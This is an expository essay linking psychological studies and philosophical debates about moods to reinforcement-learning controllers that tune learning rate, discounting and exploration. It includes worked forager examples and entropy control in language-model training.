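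Taquet and colleagues found that people in a bad mood were more likely to do something pleasant a few hours later, such as sport or a walk in nature, while people in a good mood were more likely to do something useful but less pleasant, such as housework. They call this hedonic flexibility. On their account, people are freer to neglect their mood when it is good.

Each drop of 10 points in mood multiplied the odds of going out into nature by 1.092. The effect builds up over larger differences. Between a mood of 90 and a mood of 10 there are eight such steps, and

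1.092⁸ = 2.02

so the odds roughly double. For an average person on a Sunday afternoon, the chance rises from 2.08% to 4.32%. The chance of cleaning the apartment moves the other way, from 4.43% after an unhappy morning to 5.64% after a happy one. For housework and work, the time of day and day of the week predicted behaviour better than mood did.

The statistical method may have produced some of this pattern. Taquet and colleagues held people's later mood constant to make sure it did not explain the link between earlier mood and activity. But activity itself affects later mood, so holding later mood constant can create a link where none exists. Suppose half of a group start the day with a mood score of 40 and half with 60, and each person tosses a coin to decide whether to take a walk, which adds 20 points. Among the people who end at 60, everyone who started at 40 walked and everyone who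 started at 60 stayed at home, even though mood had no influence on who walked.

The reverse happens if housework lowers mood by 20 points. Among people who end at 40, those who started at 60 did the housework and those who started at 40 did not, so a good starting mood perfectly predicts housework. Real moods change for many other reasons, which would make the distortion far weaker. But it is in the same direction as the findings, and the reported effects are small enough that a weak distortion could matter.

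Quoidbach, Taquet and colleagues, in *Happiness and Social Behavior*, found a similar pattern in the social lives of more than 30,000 people, who sought out pleasant company when they felt bad and put up with solitude or less pleasant company when they felt good. Most of the same researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check. Taquet and colleagues say an experiment is needed to establish cause, and suggest sending people cheering or upsetting messages and recording what they do next.

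### Anxiety, apathy and low mood in bandit tasks

In a bandit task, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they must learn, as in the slot-machine games. Such tasks separate two kinds of exploration. Someone may choose more randomly, which is a low β, or may deliberately choose the options they know least about. We can add the second kind to the softmax rule by giving each option a score:

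score = β × value + w × uncertainty

Suppose the forager values the fig tree at 5.2 and the plum tree at 4, with an uncertainty of 1 for the figs and 3 for the plums, and β is 1. It chooses the figs 77% of the time if w is 0 and 55% of the time if w is 0.5. A forager with w at 0 and β at 0.17 also chooses the figs 55% of the time, so we can't tell it apart from the forager with w at 0.5 by this choice. If we swap the two uncertainties, the forager with w at 0.5 chooses the figs 90% of the time, while the one with β at 0.17 still chooses them 55% of the time.

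Aberg, Toren and Paz (2021), in *A neural and behavioral trade-off between value and uncertainty underlies exploratory decisions*, studied healthy people with different levels of anxiety using a task with three options. More anxious people explored more and earned less. They based their choices less on value and more on reducing uncertainty, which corresponds to a higher w in the equation.

Xinyuan Yan and colleagues traced similar differences to how people explain missing rewards. They gave 1,001 people a three-option task in which the payoffs drifted. Anxious people tended to interpret a missing reward as a sign that the odds had changed, so they learned faster and explored more. Apathetic people tended to attribute it to chance, and they learned more slowly and explored less.

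The ideal learner's formula, α = u / (u + n), shows how such beliefs could affect choices. A learner that thinks trees often change has a higher u, and one that puts poor harvests down to chance has a higher n. Suppose an anxious forager and an apathetic one each expect 4 figs from a tree and find none. The anxious one has u = 6 and n = 2, so its α is 0.75 and it now expects 1. The apathetic one has u = 2 and n = 6, so its α is 0.25 and it still expects 3. If another tree offers 2, the anxious forager will usually leave and the apathetic one will usually stay, even if they have the same β.

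These are mostly differences between people's lasting traits, which may not match what happens when one person's mood changes. Some tasks show no difference, as in the 2026 study where people with anhedonic traits learned normally. Another study used a foraging game with threats in two online samples, of 374 and 702 people, and also tracked their moods during the game. When the game made people stressed, they changed their foraging and hiding in ways that reduced the stress. Questionnaire scores for apathy and for anxious checking predicted different behaviour, although the two traits can look alike.

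### Settings or beliefs?

The best-supported effects are a small gain in creativity from cheerful, active moods, easier switching but more distraction after brief pleasant events, and faster learning and more exploration in anxious people. A change in β alone explains none of them well. Faster learning corresponds to a higher α, but the increase seems to come from a belief that the world is changing.

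A change in γ could explain why people do their housework on good days. Researchers tested something close to this in 2023. They raised and lowered the moods of 102 people in two sessions and had them choose between a small reward with no risk, delay or effort and a larger one that involved one of the three. In a good mood, people chose the larger reward more often, whichever of the three it involved. The best model added a fixed bonus to the value of the larger reward.

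Adding a fixed bonus to an option's value differs from raising the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the value of ten pieces of fruit by 1.28 if they are three steps away (from 7.29 to 8.57), and by 2.50 if they are ten steps away. A fixed bonus of 1 adds the same amount at both distances. It also applies to a risky reward that arrives at once, which γ does not affect. A good mood therefore seems to make people more willing to accept drawbacks in general, of which delay is only one.

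Conversely, Jangraw and colleagues found that people were less likely to gamble after a rest period that lowered their mood, although the dull wait may have affected more than their mood. But in another experiment, which induced good and bad moods before a learning task, mood had no overall effect on whether people approached or avoided the options.

Beliefs explain some effects that valence cannot. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but in 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judge risks pessimistically, while angry people are about as optimistic as happy ones. A registered replication, with methods fixed in advance, supported this for optimism about risks in general but did not find the predicted differences in people's preference for risk. Fear and anger seem to change what people expect to happen more than how much risk they will take for a given expectation.

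Mood may also act through confidence. *Navigating Uncertainty* reports that a better mood made people more confident, which helped them switch effectively between exploring and sticking with a good option. Confidence is a belief about one's own judgment, but if it influences every choice a person makes, it works much like a setting. Schwarz and Clore's first experiment suggests a way to test whether a mood acts as evidence or as a setting. If people in a good mood stop favouring costly rewards once they learn that the music cheered them up, they were using the mood as evidence. If they continue, the mood has changed a setting that their beliefs about it do not affect.

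## Are moods about anything?

A belief that the figs are ripe is about the figs, and it is false if they are green. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality", which in this sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. What a state represents is its "content". A gloomy mood can be mistaken if it has content, but if it is only a setting, like a low β, it can be useful or harmful but not false.

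Much of the debate is about consciousness. Representationalists, also called intentionalists, hold that how an experience feels is nothing more than what it represents, so that seeing a blue sea is just representing the sea as blue. Moods are a hard case for them because, as Bordini (2017) explains in *Not in the Mood for Intentionalism*, moods feel like something but do not seem to be directed at anything. Fred Dretske, a leading representationalist, claimed that all mental facts are representational "plus or minus a bit", but admitted that he did not know what to say about a general feeling of depression.

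Whether moods have content is a separate question from whether that content explains how they feel. Kind (2013), in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods*, accepts that moods have content but denies that it explains the feeling.

### The case for objectless moods

John Searle pointed out in 1983 that if someone has a belief, it always makes sense to ask what they believe. But an anxious person may truthfully say that they are not anxious about anything. He concluded that some forms of anxiety, elation and nervousness have no intentionality.

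Eric Lormand gave two arguments for a similar view in 1985, which Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, sets out with a story. Annie comes home from work in an irritable mood. Her colleague Bill telephones about a problem at work while she is making dinner, and she snaps at him. Lormand's simpler argument is that her anger is about Bill, while her irritable mood is about no particular person or event. His other argument concerns how we explain what she did:

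1. If Annie snapped because she was angry with Bill for calling her at home, her anger gives her reason for snapping.
2. If she snapped because she was in an irritable mood, the mood gives no reason. We are only noting how irritable people usually behave.
3. So the mood has no content that could supply a reason.

Price answers both arguments. The judgement that it is raining is not about any particular thing either, but it has content. A state with content can also affect behaviour without supplying a reason. Suppose Annie agrees to give Bill a pay rise because she has just noticed a large spider coming towards her. Her perception is about the spider, but the spider is not her reason for agreeing.

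Kind finds the same gap in Searle's reasoning. Moods are typically directed at nothing in particular, but it does not follow that they are directed at nothing at all. Anyone who thinks moods have no content therefore needs to explain what they are instead.

### Moods as changes in processing

In *Towards a computational theory of mood* (2000), Sizer identifies moods with processes in the mind's functional architecture, the basic machinery that stores and retrieves memories and directs attention. Sizer argues in the dissertation *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000) that moods affect memory, attention, problem-solving and how people categorize things, whatever they are thinking about. A change in the machinery would have this effect because it would influence every thought the machinery handles, regardless of content. Sizer concludes that moods are biases in the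 machinery and not representations, so they are not about anything.

Suppose the forager remembers ten harvests from a fig tree, five of 10 pieces and five of 2. If it recalls them all equally easily, it expects an average of 6. If a gloomy mood makes poor harvests twice as easy to recall, it expects

(1 × 10 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 4.7

The forager's expectation about the tree is too low. The bias that lowered it is not about anything, and it would lower the forager's expectations of plums in the same way. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's emotion signals similarly set the mind's mode without denoting anything.

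Sizer's theory explains why moods affect so much, but a state can have broad effects and still be about something. Believing there is a burglar in the house also changes what a person notices and remembers, and that belief is plainly about the burglar.

The theory also implies that moods are cognitively impenetrable, meaning roughly that a person's beliefs cannot alter them in a rational way. This is harder to defend, since good news can lift a bad mood, and Annie might be irritable because she believes that her difficult father is about to call. Sizer could reply that such beliefs merely trigger a mood, as coffee can. But Annie's belief would also make her irritability understandable, which coffee would not do.

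### The world as the object of moods

Perhaps moods seem to lack objects because their object is so large. *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* (Crane, 1998) defends a view of this kind against Searle's claim that anxiety can be undirected.

 Crane grants Searle that people often cannot say what they are anxious about, but replies that people are not always the best authorities on their own minds. Nor can Crane simply say that the hidden cause is the object, because causes and objects come apart. A drug may cause someone to hate a person without the hatred being about the drug. Crane's main argument asks what undirected anxiety has in common with ordinary anxiety about something:

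1. The shared feature must be something the anxious person can notice, because Searle appeals to what is obvious from experience.
2. If undirected anxiety has no content, the feature cannot be a way of dealing with the world, such as an obsessive concern with trivial details. It must be a pure feeling that points to nothing beyond itself.
3. A pure feeling has no built-in link to any particular state. Red things might look to one person as green things look to another, so contentment could feel to one person exactly as anxiety feels to another.
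4. This is very hard to believe, so undirected anxiety is not a pure feeling.

Crane proposes that an anxious person sees the world as a potentially disturbing place for them, and that a depressed person sees it as pointless and colourless. The two kinds of anxiety share a way of apprehending the world, an idea Crane takes from Jean-Paul Sartre.

The argument does not refute Sizer's theory, because a state can change how someone deals with the world without being about the world. A dimmer switch, for example, changes how everything in a room looks without being about the room. Someone who thinks moods are pure feelings could also say that anxiety is unpleasant by nature, so contentment could never feel like anxiety.

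*The mark of the mental* argues that moods lack both of the minimal features Crane requires of intentional states: the state's object need not exist, as when astronomers believed in the nonexistent planet Vulcan, and the state presents its object in a certain way. Crane can say that a mood presents the world as bleak or threatening, but it is hard to see how a mood's object could fail to exist if that object is the world.

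"Everything seems bleak" might report what a mood represents, or only describe how the person feels. In *Intentionalism about moods*, Mendelovici (2013) thinks some moods represent the whole world as being a certain way and others do not. Mere sadness feels different from the sadness someone expresses by saying that everything is terrible, and this would be hard to explain if all sadness represented the whole world as bad. Mendelovici adds that an animal would need a rather sophisticated mind to represent the world as a whole, but does not seem to need one to have moods.

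Another problem with the view that moods are about the whole world is that almost every cheerful or gloomy mood would be wrong, since the world is never uniformly wonderful or terrible. Mitchell (2018), in *The Intentionality and Intelligibility of Moods*, argues that moods are directed at a person's total environment. This avoids the problem, because a person's environment can be hostile or pleasant for a while.

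Michael Tye proposed that moods represent the body. In his view, a mood is a sensory response to the body leaving its normal range of physical states. Kind objects that someone briefly furious with another driver notices a flushed face and trembling hands, but someone irritable for days may notice nothing about their body.

### Qualities attached to nothing

Mendelovici accepts that some moods have no object but argues that they have content anyway. When someone fears a dog, the scariness seems to belong to the dog, as blueness seems to belong to the sea. Mendelovici concludes that the fear represents this scariness. A fearful mood has the same quality, so on this view it must represent scariness too, but without attaching it to anything. Kind reports that Mendelovici compares an emotion to highlighting something with a highlighter pen and a mood to the ink alone.

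The theory fits cases of sudden elation in which a person is attending to nothing in particular. It also explains why an irritable mood easily becomes irritation at someone, since the quality is already there and only has to be attached to an object. But we may not be able to represent a quality without representing something as having it. We never seem to see blue without seeing something blue. Mendelovici replies that we can think *cat* without thinking anything about a cat.

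A problem with that reply is that an anxious mood would have content but could never be mistaken. The bare thought *cat* is neither true nor false, and neither is a representation of scariness attached to nothing. The highlighter comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Ink still in the pen marks nothing, and perhaps the feeling likewise represents something only when it attaches to an object.

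A perceptual theory of moods holds that they are about something the person cannot identify. On this view, an irritable person perceives something as offensive but cannot tell what. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan's anguish annoys him like an object left in the wrong place that one is slow to notice. Irritability can be mistaken on this view, because there may be nothing offensive around. Mendelovici objects that some moods do not seem to involve even an unidentified object.

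Kind argues that none of these contents explains how moods feel. An elated woman walking down a street may find the shabby shopfront, the surly neighbour and the overflowing dumpster all delightful. If her mood is about each thing in turn, its content keeps changing, but her elation may feel the same throughout. A new father rocking his daughter to sleep can become more elated without his daughter, or the world, seeming any more wonderful than before.

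These examples count against reducing the feeling of a mood to its content, but they do not show that moods have no content. They also rely on readers sharing Kind's judgements. A representationalist could reply that the father's deepening elation does make things seem better to him, if only slightly.

Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That*, defends representationalism by arguing that moods have no content and therefore do not feel like anything, since a state without content has no feeling. Presumably the feelings of a gloomy week would then come from the sad thoughts and emotions that the mood encourages. This position conflicts with the ordinary idea that a mood is itself something we feel.

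### Can a mood be unfitting?

People criticise moods, for example by telling a friend that there is no reason to be so gloomy, or by saying that a colleague's cheerfulness is out of place when the company is failing. According to the fittingness argument, this is evidence that moods have content. The reasoning is that a state can be unfitting only if it presents things as being some way that they are not. Since moods can be unfitting, they must present things as being some way.

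It is unclear how strongly people believe that moods can be unfitting. In 2005 the psychologist Siemer asked people to rate how justified their moods were on a seven-point scale, from absolutely unjustified to absolutely justified. The average was 3.88, near the middle, while emotions were rated as more justified. Siemer later took this to mean that people regard moods as neither justified nor unjustified. But the standard deviation was 1.99, about what random choices among the seven points would produce, so people may hold strong and opposite views about different moods.

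The other premise is weaker, because things without content can also be unfitting. A high gear is wrong for a steep hill, even though it does not represent the hill as flat. A learning rate of 0.05 is unsuitable in an orchard that changes every week. Kos (2024) argues in *Can Non-Intentional Moods Be Rational?* that moods could be rational even if they had no objects.

However, besides calling moods unsuitable, we ask for reasons for them and treat some of those reasons as good. If two people are equally gloomy, one after a month of bad news and the other because of a fever, we would usually say that only the first has something to be gloomy about, even though the gloom may be equally unhelpful to both. Mitchell similarly argues that we experience some moods as intelligible responses to our surroundings. This suggests that a mood's connection with evidence matters, as well as its effects.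 It does not prove that moods have content, because "something to be gloomy about" could just mean an ordinary cause of gloom.

### When a running estimate has content

In the momentum model, mood is a running average of surprises, which certainly carries information about the environment. Price uses a weak definition of information, on which a state carries the information that something is the case if the state makes it more probable. Suppose harvests are rising on half of all days, and the forager is in a good mood on 70% of those days and on 30% of the others. When its mood is good, the probability that harvests are rising is

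(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

which is above 0.5, so its mood carries the information that harvests are rising.

Representation requires more than carrying information. The width of a tree's growth rings carries probabilistic information about past weather, but the rings do not represent the weather to the tree. Price, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, adds a requirement about use. A state represents a condition if the mechanism that produces it has the function of bringing about some response when that condition holds, and if states of that kind normally carry the information that the condition holds. "Normally" refers to the past occasions that explain why the mechanism exists, which may have been rare.

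Price applies this test to irritability and apprehension, which may be states of vigilance. An irritable person notices insults sooner and reacts to them more strongly, which would be useful among hostile people. On this account, the signal behind Annie's irritability represents a higher than usual chance that people will soon treat her offensively. The signal can therefore be wrong, for example when too much coffee caused it or when it persists after the hostile people have gone.

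An apprehensive mood also differs from objectless panic. Someone who wakes at night in terror without knowing why is in a state that represents a present threat and urges them to flee or hide. An apprehensive person is ready to flee but has no urge to do so. If apprehension were only a very general fear, we might expect the apprehensive person to have a weak urge to flee from everything.

Price admits that claims about the functions of moods are hard to establish. The test is also easy to pass, since even the signal that triggers an eye blink passes it. Someone who reserves "representation" for states that can serve as premises in reasoning would exclude both the blink signal and moods. Price accepts that moods probably do not serve as premises, and calls the states behind moods signals. Part of the dispute about content therefore concerns how much a state must do to count as representing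 something.

### A setting that is also an estimate

The momentum model passes Price's test if evolution kept mood because it helped animals adjust to changing rewards. We can also use the model to work out how large a change a mood represents. In the earlier examples, harvests that rose faster gave the forager a better mood, so we can read a mood of 2.5 as indicating a rise of 1 piece a visit.

The same number is also a setting, because it changes the perceived size of every reward. The metal strip in a thermostat is similar. It bends as the room warms, and the bend switches off the heating. If a lamp is placed beside it, the strip indicates a warm room and the heating goes off even though the room is cold.

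Suppose a drug raises the forager's mood to 2.5 in an orchard where every tree yields a steady 10 and the forager expects 10. Its mood now indicates rising harvests, which is false. The forager treats the next harvest as 12.5 and raises its expectation to

10 + 0.2 × (12.5 − 10) = 10.5

although nothing has changed. An unstable loop between mood and learning produces the same kind of error without a drug.

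A learning rate is less clearly about anything than a mood is. An α of 0.8 is not true or false in itself, and an engineer who chooses it by hand may know nothing about the orchard. But an ideal learner would choose so high an α only if its estimate were much more uncertain than the harvests themselves. If a brain raises α when its surroundings become less stable, and does so because this has helped in the past, then a high α can indicate instability, and that indication can be wrong. It still conveys less than a mood, because it does not indicate whether things are getting better or worse. The table gives the results of Price's test for these cases.

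| State | Does it depend on past harvests? | Does it change later learning? | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running average that feeds into nothing | Yes | No | Nothing, though it carries information |
| A learning rate set by hand | No | Yes | Nothing |
| A learning rate that adjusts to the orchard | Yes | Yes | How unstable the orchard is |
| Momentum mood | Yes | Yes | Whether harvests are rising or falling |
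| Momentum mood raised by a drug | No | Yes | That harvests are rising, falsely |

A drug-induced mood is still about something because moods of that kind normally depend on harvests. A learning rate set by hand has no history of depending on harvests, so this reason does not apply to it.

Muk Wong reaches a similar combination from Sizer's side of the debate. As McGuire describes in *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy*, Wong keeps Sizer's idea that moods are biases in processing, and adds that mood monitors a person's mental and physical energy against the demands of the environment and biases processing accordingly. If Wong is right, Sizer may be right about what a mood does to thought but wrong that it has no content.

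Mood could also affect Annie's judgement in either of two ways. Suppose she normally thinks there is a 20% chance that an evening call from Bill is inconsiderate, and his tone doubles the odds, raising the chance to 33%. If her irritable mood makes her start at 50%, the same tone raises the chance to 67%. Her mood then acts as evidence about how people are likely to treat her. Alternatively, her mood may only direct her attention to his tone and away from the urgency of his problem, causing her anger without giving her grounds for it. Price thinks moods could have content in either case.

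What a mood represents depends on why animals have moods, which remains unsettled. For example, a lottery winner's mood might return to normal after a year. That neutral mood is accurate if the function of mood is to track whether rewards are rising or falling, because the winner's life is no longer improving, but it is inaccurate if the function is to track how rewarding the surroundings are.

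## Which controllers in reinforcement learning work like moods?

Many artificial learners adjust their own α, γ and exploration as they learn, which is what the learning theories say moods do for animals. Engineers used to choose these settings by hand, or let α shrink and β grow on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule works only while the environment stays the same. If a forager's α has shrunk to 0.01 by the time the season changes, it will barely update its expectations. The automatic controllers that replaced these schedules respond to different signals, and few closely resemble moods.

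### Keeping the noise that pays

Nicolas Schweighofer and Kenji Doya proposed an early general method in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2003). The agent adds a little random noise to a metaparameter, acts with the altered value for a while, and compares its short-run average reward with its long-run average. If rewards have risen, it keeps part of the noise. If they have fallen, it moves the metaparameter the other way. For β, the rule is

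change in β = step size × (short-run average − long-run average) × noise

Suppose the forager's β is 1 and the noise is +0.1, so it acts with a β of 1.1. Its short-run average is 6 pieces of fruit, its long-run average is 5, and the step size is 0.5. Then β changes by

0.5 × (6 − 5) × 0.1 = 0.05

and becomes 1.05. If the short-run average had been 4, β would have fallen to 0.95.

A single step can change β in the wrong direction, because the harvest may have improved for unrelated reasons. But the noise is positive as often as it is negative, so these coincidences cancel out over many steps, leaving the effect of β. The agent can tune α and γ at the same time, each with its own noise.

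Schweighofer and Doya tested the method on a simulated button-pressing task, where each press determined both the immediate reward and the next picture, and on a control task. The method found suitable settings and kept adjusting them when the environment changed. It has its own parameters, two shared and three for each metaparameter, so tuning α, β and γ takes eleven. They ask whether these would need a learning method too.

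The gap between the two averages resembles a mood in that it is positive when things are going better than usual, but it has no fixed effect on behaviour. When the forager is doing well, β rises if the noise was positive and falls if it was negative, because the gap shows only whether the last random change to β worked.

Later work uses the same idea. *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Adaptation as a Mechanism for Learning in Brains and Machines* describes a learner that tunes the size of its own noise, using the reward prediction error in place of the gap. When the correct answer flipped from +1 to −1, this learner found the new answer faster than one with fixed noise. *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process* applies a similar rule to how people correct their movements. In that model, the learning rate rises if people earn more for learning more and falls if they earn more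 for learning less. *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) instead runs several learners with different settings side by side and selects which ones continue based on their performance on the task.

### Controllers in well-known algorithms

Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. It measures variety by entropy. For a choice between two trees, entropy is 0 if the forager always picks the same one and 0.69 if it picks each half of the time. The agent maximises

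reward + T × entropy

where T is the exploration temperature, equal to 1/β. In a later version, the algorithm tunes T towards a target entropy, raising it when the agent's choices are less varied than the target and lowering it when they are more varied.

Suppose the target is 0.5 and the forager values figs at 5.2 and plums at 4. The controller settles at a β of about 1.16, and the forager picks the figs 80% of the time. If the difference in value doubles, the controller halves β to 0.58, and the forager still picks the figs 80% of the time. So the temperature depends on how varied the agent's choices are, regardless of whether its harvests are good or bad.

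Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, was the first agent to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. It has 32 settings, each combining a discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, with a curiosity weight, which sets how much the agent values reaching unfamiliar situations. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picks a setting, favouring those that have scored well in recent episodes and those it has rarely tried. If curious, short-sighted play scores best early in training and patient play scores best later, the algorithm shifts its choices to match.

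Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver showed in 2018 how an agent can learn γ using calculus instead of adding noise. The agent updates itself using its current γ, then measures its performance on new experience. Because every step of the update is a formula, the agent can calculate how quickly that performance would have changed if γ had been slightly higher. This rate of change is called a meta-gradient. The agent multiplies it by a step size and adds the result to γ, so a meta-gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05 raise γ from 0.9 to 0.91.

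A recurrent agent can adjust its learning without an explicit setting to tune. Its neural network carries activity over from one step to the next. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) explains that slowly training the network's connection weights creates a second learning algorithm, which runs in this activity. According to OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, after enough training on bandit tasks, the network can learn a new bandit task even with its weights frozen, because its activity keeps track of which options have been rewarded. Cook and colleagues note that when the training tasks included stable and volatile phases, the network learned to infer how volatile a task was and to adjust its learning rate to match.

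### Adaptive entropy control in language models

Since 2025, researchers have used controllers like the one in soft actor-critic to train language models to reason. A model attempts a problem, receives a reward if its answer is correct, and becomes more likely to produce similar text. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a common failure called entropy collapse, in which the model's output becomes too uniform early in training, so it explores too little and learning stalls.

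Adding an entropy bonus to the reward can prevent this, but the right weight for the bonus changes during training. A fixed weight is often enough for robots and games, according to *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025). In the paper's language-model example, entropy was steady at first but fluctuated drastically after step 200, while performance stopped improving. The proposed controller keeps entropy within a band by changing the weight in proportion to how far entropy is outside it. The controller doesn't change the weight while entropy is inside the band.

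Suppose the band runs from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight is 0.010 and the step size is 0.05. If entropy falls to 0.1, the weight becomes

0.010 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.015

If entropy climbs to 0.5, the same calculation lowers the weight to 0.005.

Other versions are simpler. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a rule that raises the weight on the entropy bonus by a fixed step whenever entropy is below a threshold and lowers it by the same step otherwise. *Scaling Up RL* reports that switching the bonus on and off around a target entropy was flexible, but that the target needed careful calibration.

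*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) addresses this problem by basing the target on the model's entropy at the start of training. Without retuning, the method also worked on a different set of mathematics problems and two other base models. It learned faster early on than a method that limits entropy loss indirectly, and its final performance matched or exceeded that of standard training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proposes an adaptive controller, along with a way to estimate entropy that needs less memory.

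There is fairly good evidence that adaptive entropy control helps. But these controllers regulate training, and the entropy bonus plays no part once training ends.

### Learning rules found by machine

The controllers described so far tune numbers inside rules that people designed. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine discover the rule itself. A neural network took an agent's recent experience as input and produced the targets for the agent's updates. The researchers trained many agents this way in many environments, and used meta-gradients to adjust the network so that the agents collected more reward. The resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on the Atari games, and also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it.

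The network has a memory that persists across updates throughout an agent's lifetime, so the rule can update an unskilled agent differently from a skilled one. That memory could contain something like a mood if it tracked how well things had been going and changed how the agent learned from everything, but we can't tell from a good score whether it does.

### A controller built from theories of brain chemicals

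Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, combined Doya's map of brain chemicals with Yu and Dayan's theory of uncertainty. Their agent estimates two quantities. One is its own ignorance, E, which it measures by training several learners at once and seeing how much their estimates differ. The other, A, is how much the rewards vary by chance. It then sets

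α = E / (E + A)

β = 1 / (average E over all options)

This α follows the ideal learner's formula from earlier sections. Suppose the season has just changed, so E is 4 for both trees, and A is 1. Then α is 0.8 and β is 0.25, and the forager picks a fig tree valued at 5.2 over a plum tree valued at 4 only 57% of the time. Once the learners largely agree and E has fallen to 0.25, α is 0.2, β is 4, and the forager picks the fig tree 99% of the time.

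Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a five-option bandit whose payoffs changed from time to time. Over 210 runs, they compared it with two standard methods that they had tuned for the task, but they did not tune their own agent. Just after a change, the agent lost more reward than the other methods, but it chose better by the end of each period between changes and lost less in total. Its advantage grew with the number of changes. Versions given the true uncertainties did better still, so the agent's uncertainty estimates limited its performance. Lee and colleagues sketch how to extend the method to larger problems, but they report results only for bandits.

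### A mood signal that sets exploration

Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, used the gap between short-run and long-run average reward more directly than Schweighofer and Doya had. He scaled it to a number from 0 to 1, called it artificial affect, and let it set β:

β = affect × (highest β − lowest β) + lowest β

Suppose β can range from 0.2 to 1.8. When affect is neutral, at 0.5, β is 1 and the forager picks the figs over the plums 77% of the time. If a bad run lowers affect to 0.1, β falls to 0.36 and the forager picks the figs 61% of the time. The forager therefore explores more when it is doing badly than when it is doing well.

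In one test, agents searched a small maze with food at the end of one arm. After 200 trials the food stopped giving a reward and water in the other arm became the goal, and the goals kept switching. Averaged over 800 runs, agents with affect found the new goal in fewer steps than agents with a fixed β. In the later switches, the fixed agents needed 1.25 to 2 times as many steps. Fixed agents that explored a lot came closest to the agents with affect, but they never settled on the shortest route. Agents with the opposite link, in which good affect led to more exploration, did worse.

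In another maze, a small reward lay close to the start and a larger one further away. The agents with affect quickly learned to collect the small reward and later moved on to the large one. Broekens playfully says that the agent "gets bored". Once the small reward has become normal, the short-run and long-run averages are equal, so affect returns to neutral and β falls far enough for the agent to explore again.

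Broekens accepts that in a maze that never changes, exploring a lot at first and then gradually less would work better. The mazes were also tiny. The link he found useful between mood and exploration appears to conflict with Dreisbach and Goschke's experiment, in which pleasant pictures helped students drop an old rule but made them more distractible. He suggests that the pictures may have acted as rewards, teaching students to respond to red and ignore blue. Students would then find it hard to start responding to blue, but easier to learn a response to yellow, which they had not learned to respond to or ignore. He calls this explanation speculative, and it doesn't settle whether good moods make people explore more or less.

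### Stress as a learning rate

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, gave an agent three signals, each of which controls one setting. "Stress" raises α, "curiosity" sets how random the agent's actions are, and "confidence" limits how far one update can change its behaviour. Stress is a running average of bad surprises. Good surprises count as zero:

new stress = 0.95 × stress + 0.05 × (size of the bad surprise)

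α = base α × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so α can reach at most six times its base value. If a calm forager finds 6 fewer pieces of fruit than it expected, its stress rises to 0.3 and its α to about 2.5 times the base value. If nothing else goes wrong, its stress halves in about 14 steps.

The agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. After 500 episodes, Tiwari roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass. Stress rose to 3.5 and α to 0.0018, and the agent recovered within about 50 episodes. Averaged over five runs, it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for a standard agent. When Tiwari disabled the link between stress and α, the agent failed the test.

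This comparison was unfair to the standard agent, whose schedule had cut its learning rate α to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed, 180 times lower than the stressed agent's. Stress also settled at about 4 instead of returning to its old level. At 4, tanh is almost exactly 1, so from then on the stressed agent was in effect using a constant α of 0.0018. A standard agent with that learning rate throughout might have recovered as well, but Tiwari did not test one.

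In *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, Chalmers and Luczak (2022) found that an agent can also adapt to change without any global signal. Their rule multiplies each prediction error by the probability of the action that led to it. Suppose the forager picks the fig tree 90% of the time and expects 10 pieces there. With α at 0.5, finding the tree empty lowers its expectation by 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. If it picked the tree only 10% of the time, the same disappointment would lower its expectation by only 0.5. The forager therefore abandons a failed favourite quickly but is slow to form a new preference.

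On a seven-option bandit that changed every 100 steps, this rule earned more over the whole run than ordinary learning, even with the best α for ordinary learning. With many options it did worse, because the agent spent too long testing them. A controller that works like a mood would have to beat simple local rules like this one, as well as agents with fixed settings.

### The controllers and the five marks

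The table applies the five marks of a mood from the first section to these controllers. The entropy controllers include soft actor-critic's temperature and the ones for language models.

| Controller | Affects many decisions | Driven by past outcomes | Outlasts its cause | Changes how later events count | Drifts back to a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that pays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it tunes α or γ | No |
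| Entropy controllers | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Agent57's bandit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta-gradients for γ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activity of a recurrent agent | Within one task | Yes | Until a reset | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty that sets α and β | Yes, through β | Yes | Yes | Yes, through α | Yes, as it learns |
| Affect that sets β | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stress that sets α | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By design, but not in the test |

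Most controllers fail the last mark, returning to baseline, because engineers built them to find good settings and stay there. After Schweighofer and Doya's method moves β to 1.05, β has no tendency to return to 1. A recurrent agent's activity usually ends with a reset instead of fading, and Chalmers and Luczak point out that such a network has to receive a signal whenever the task changes.

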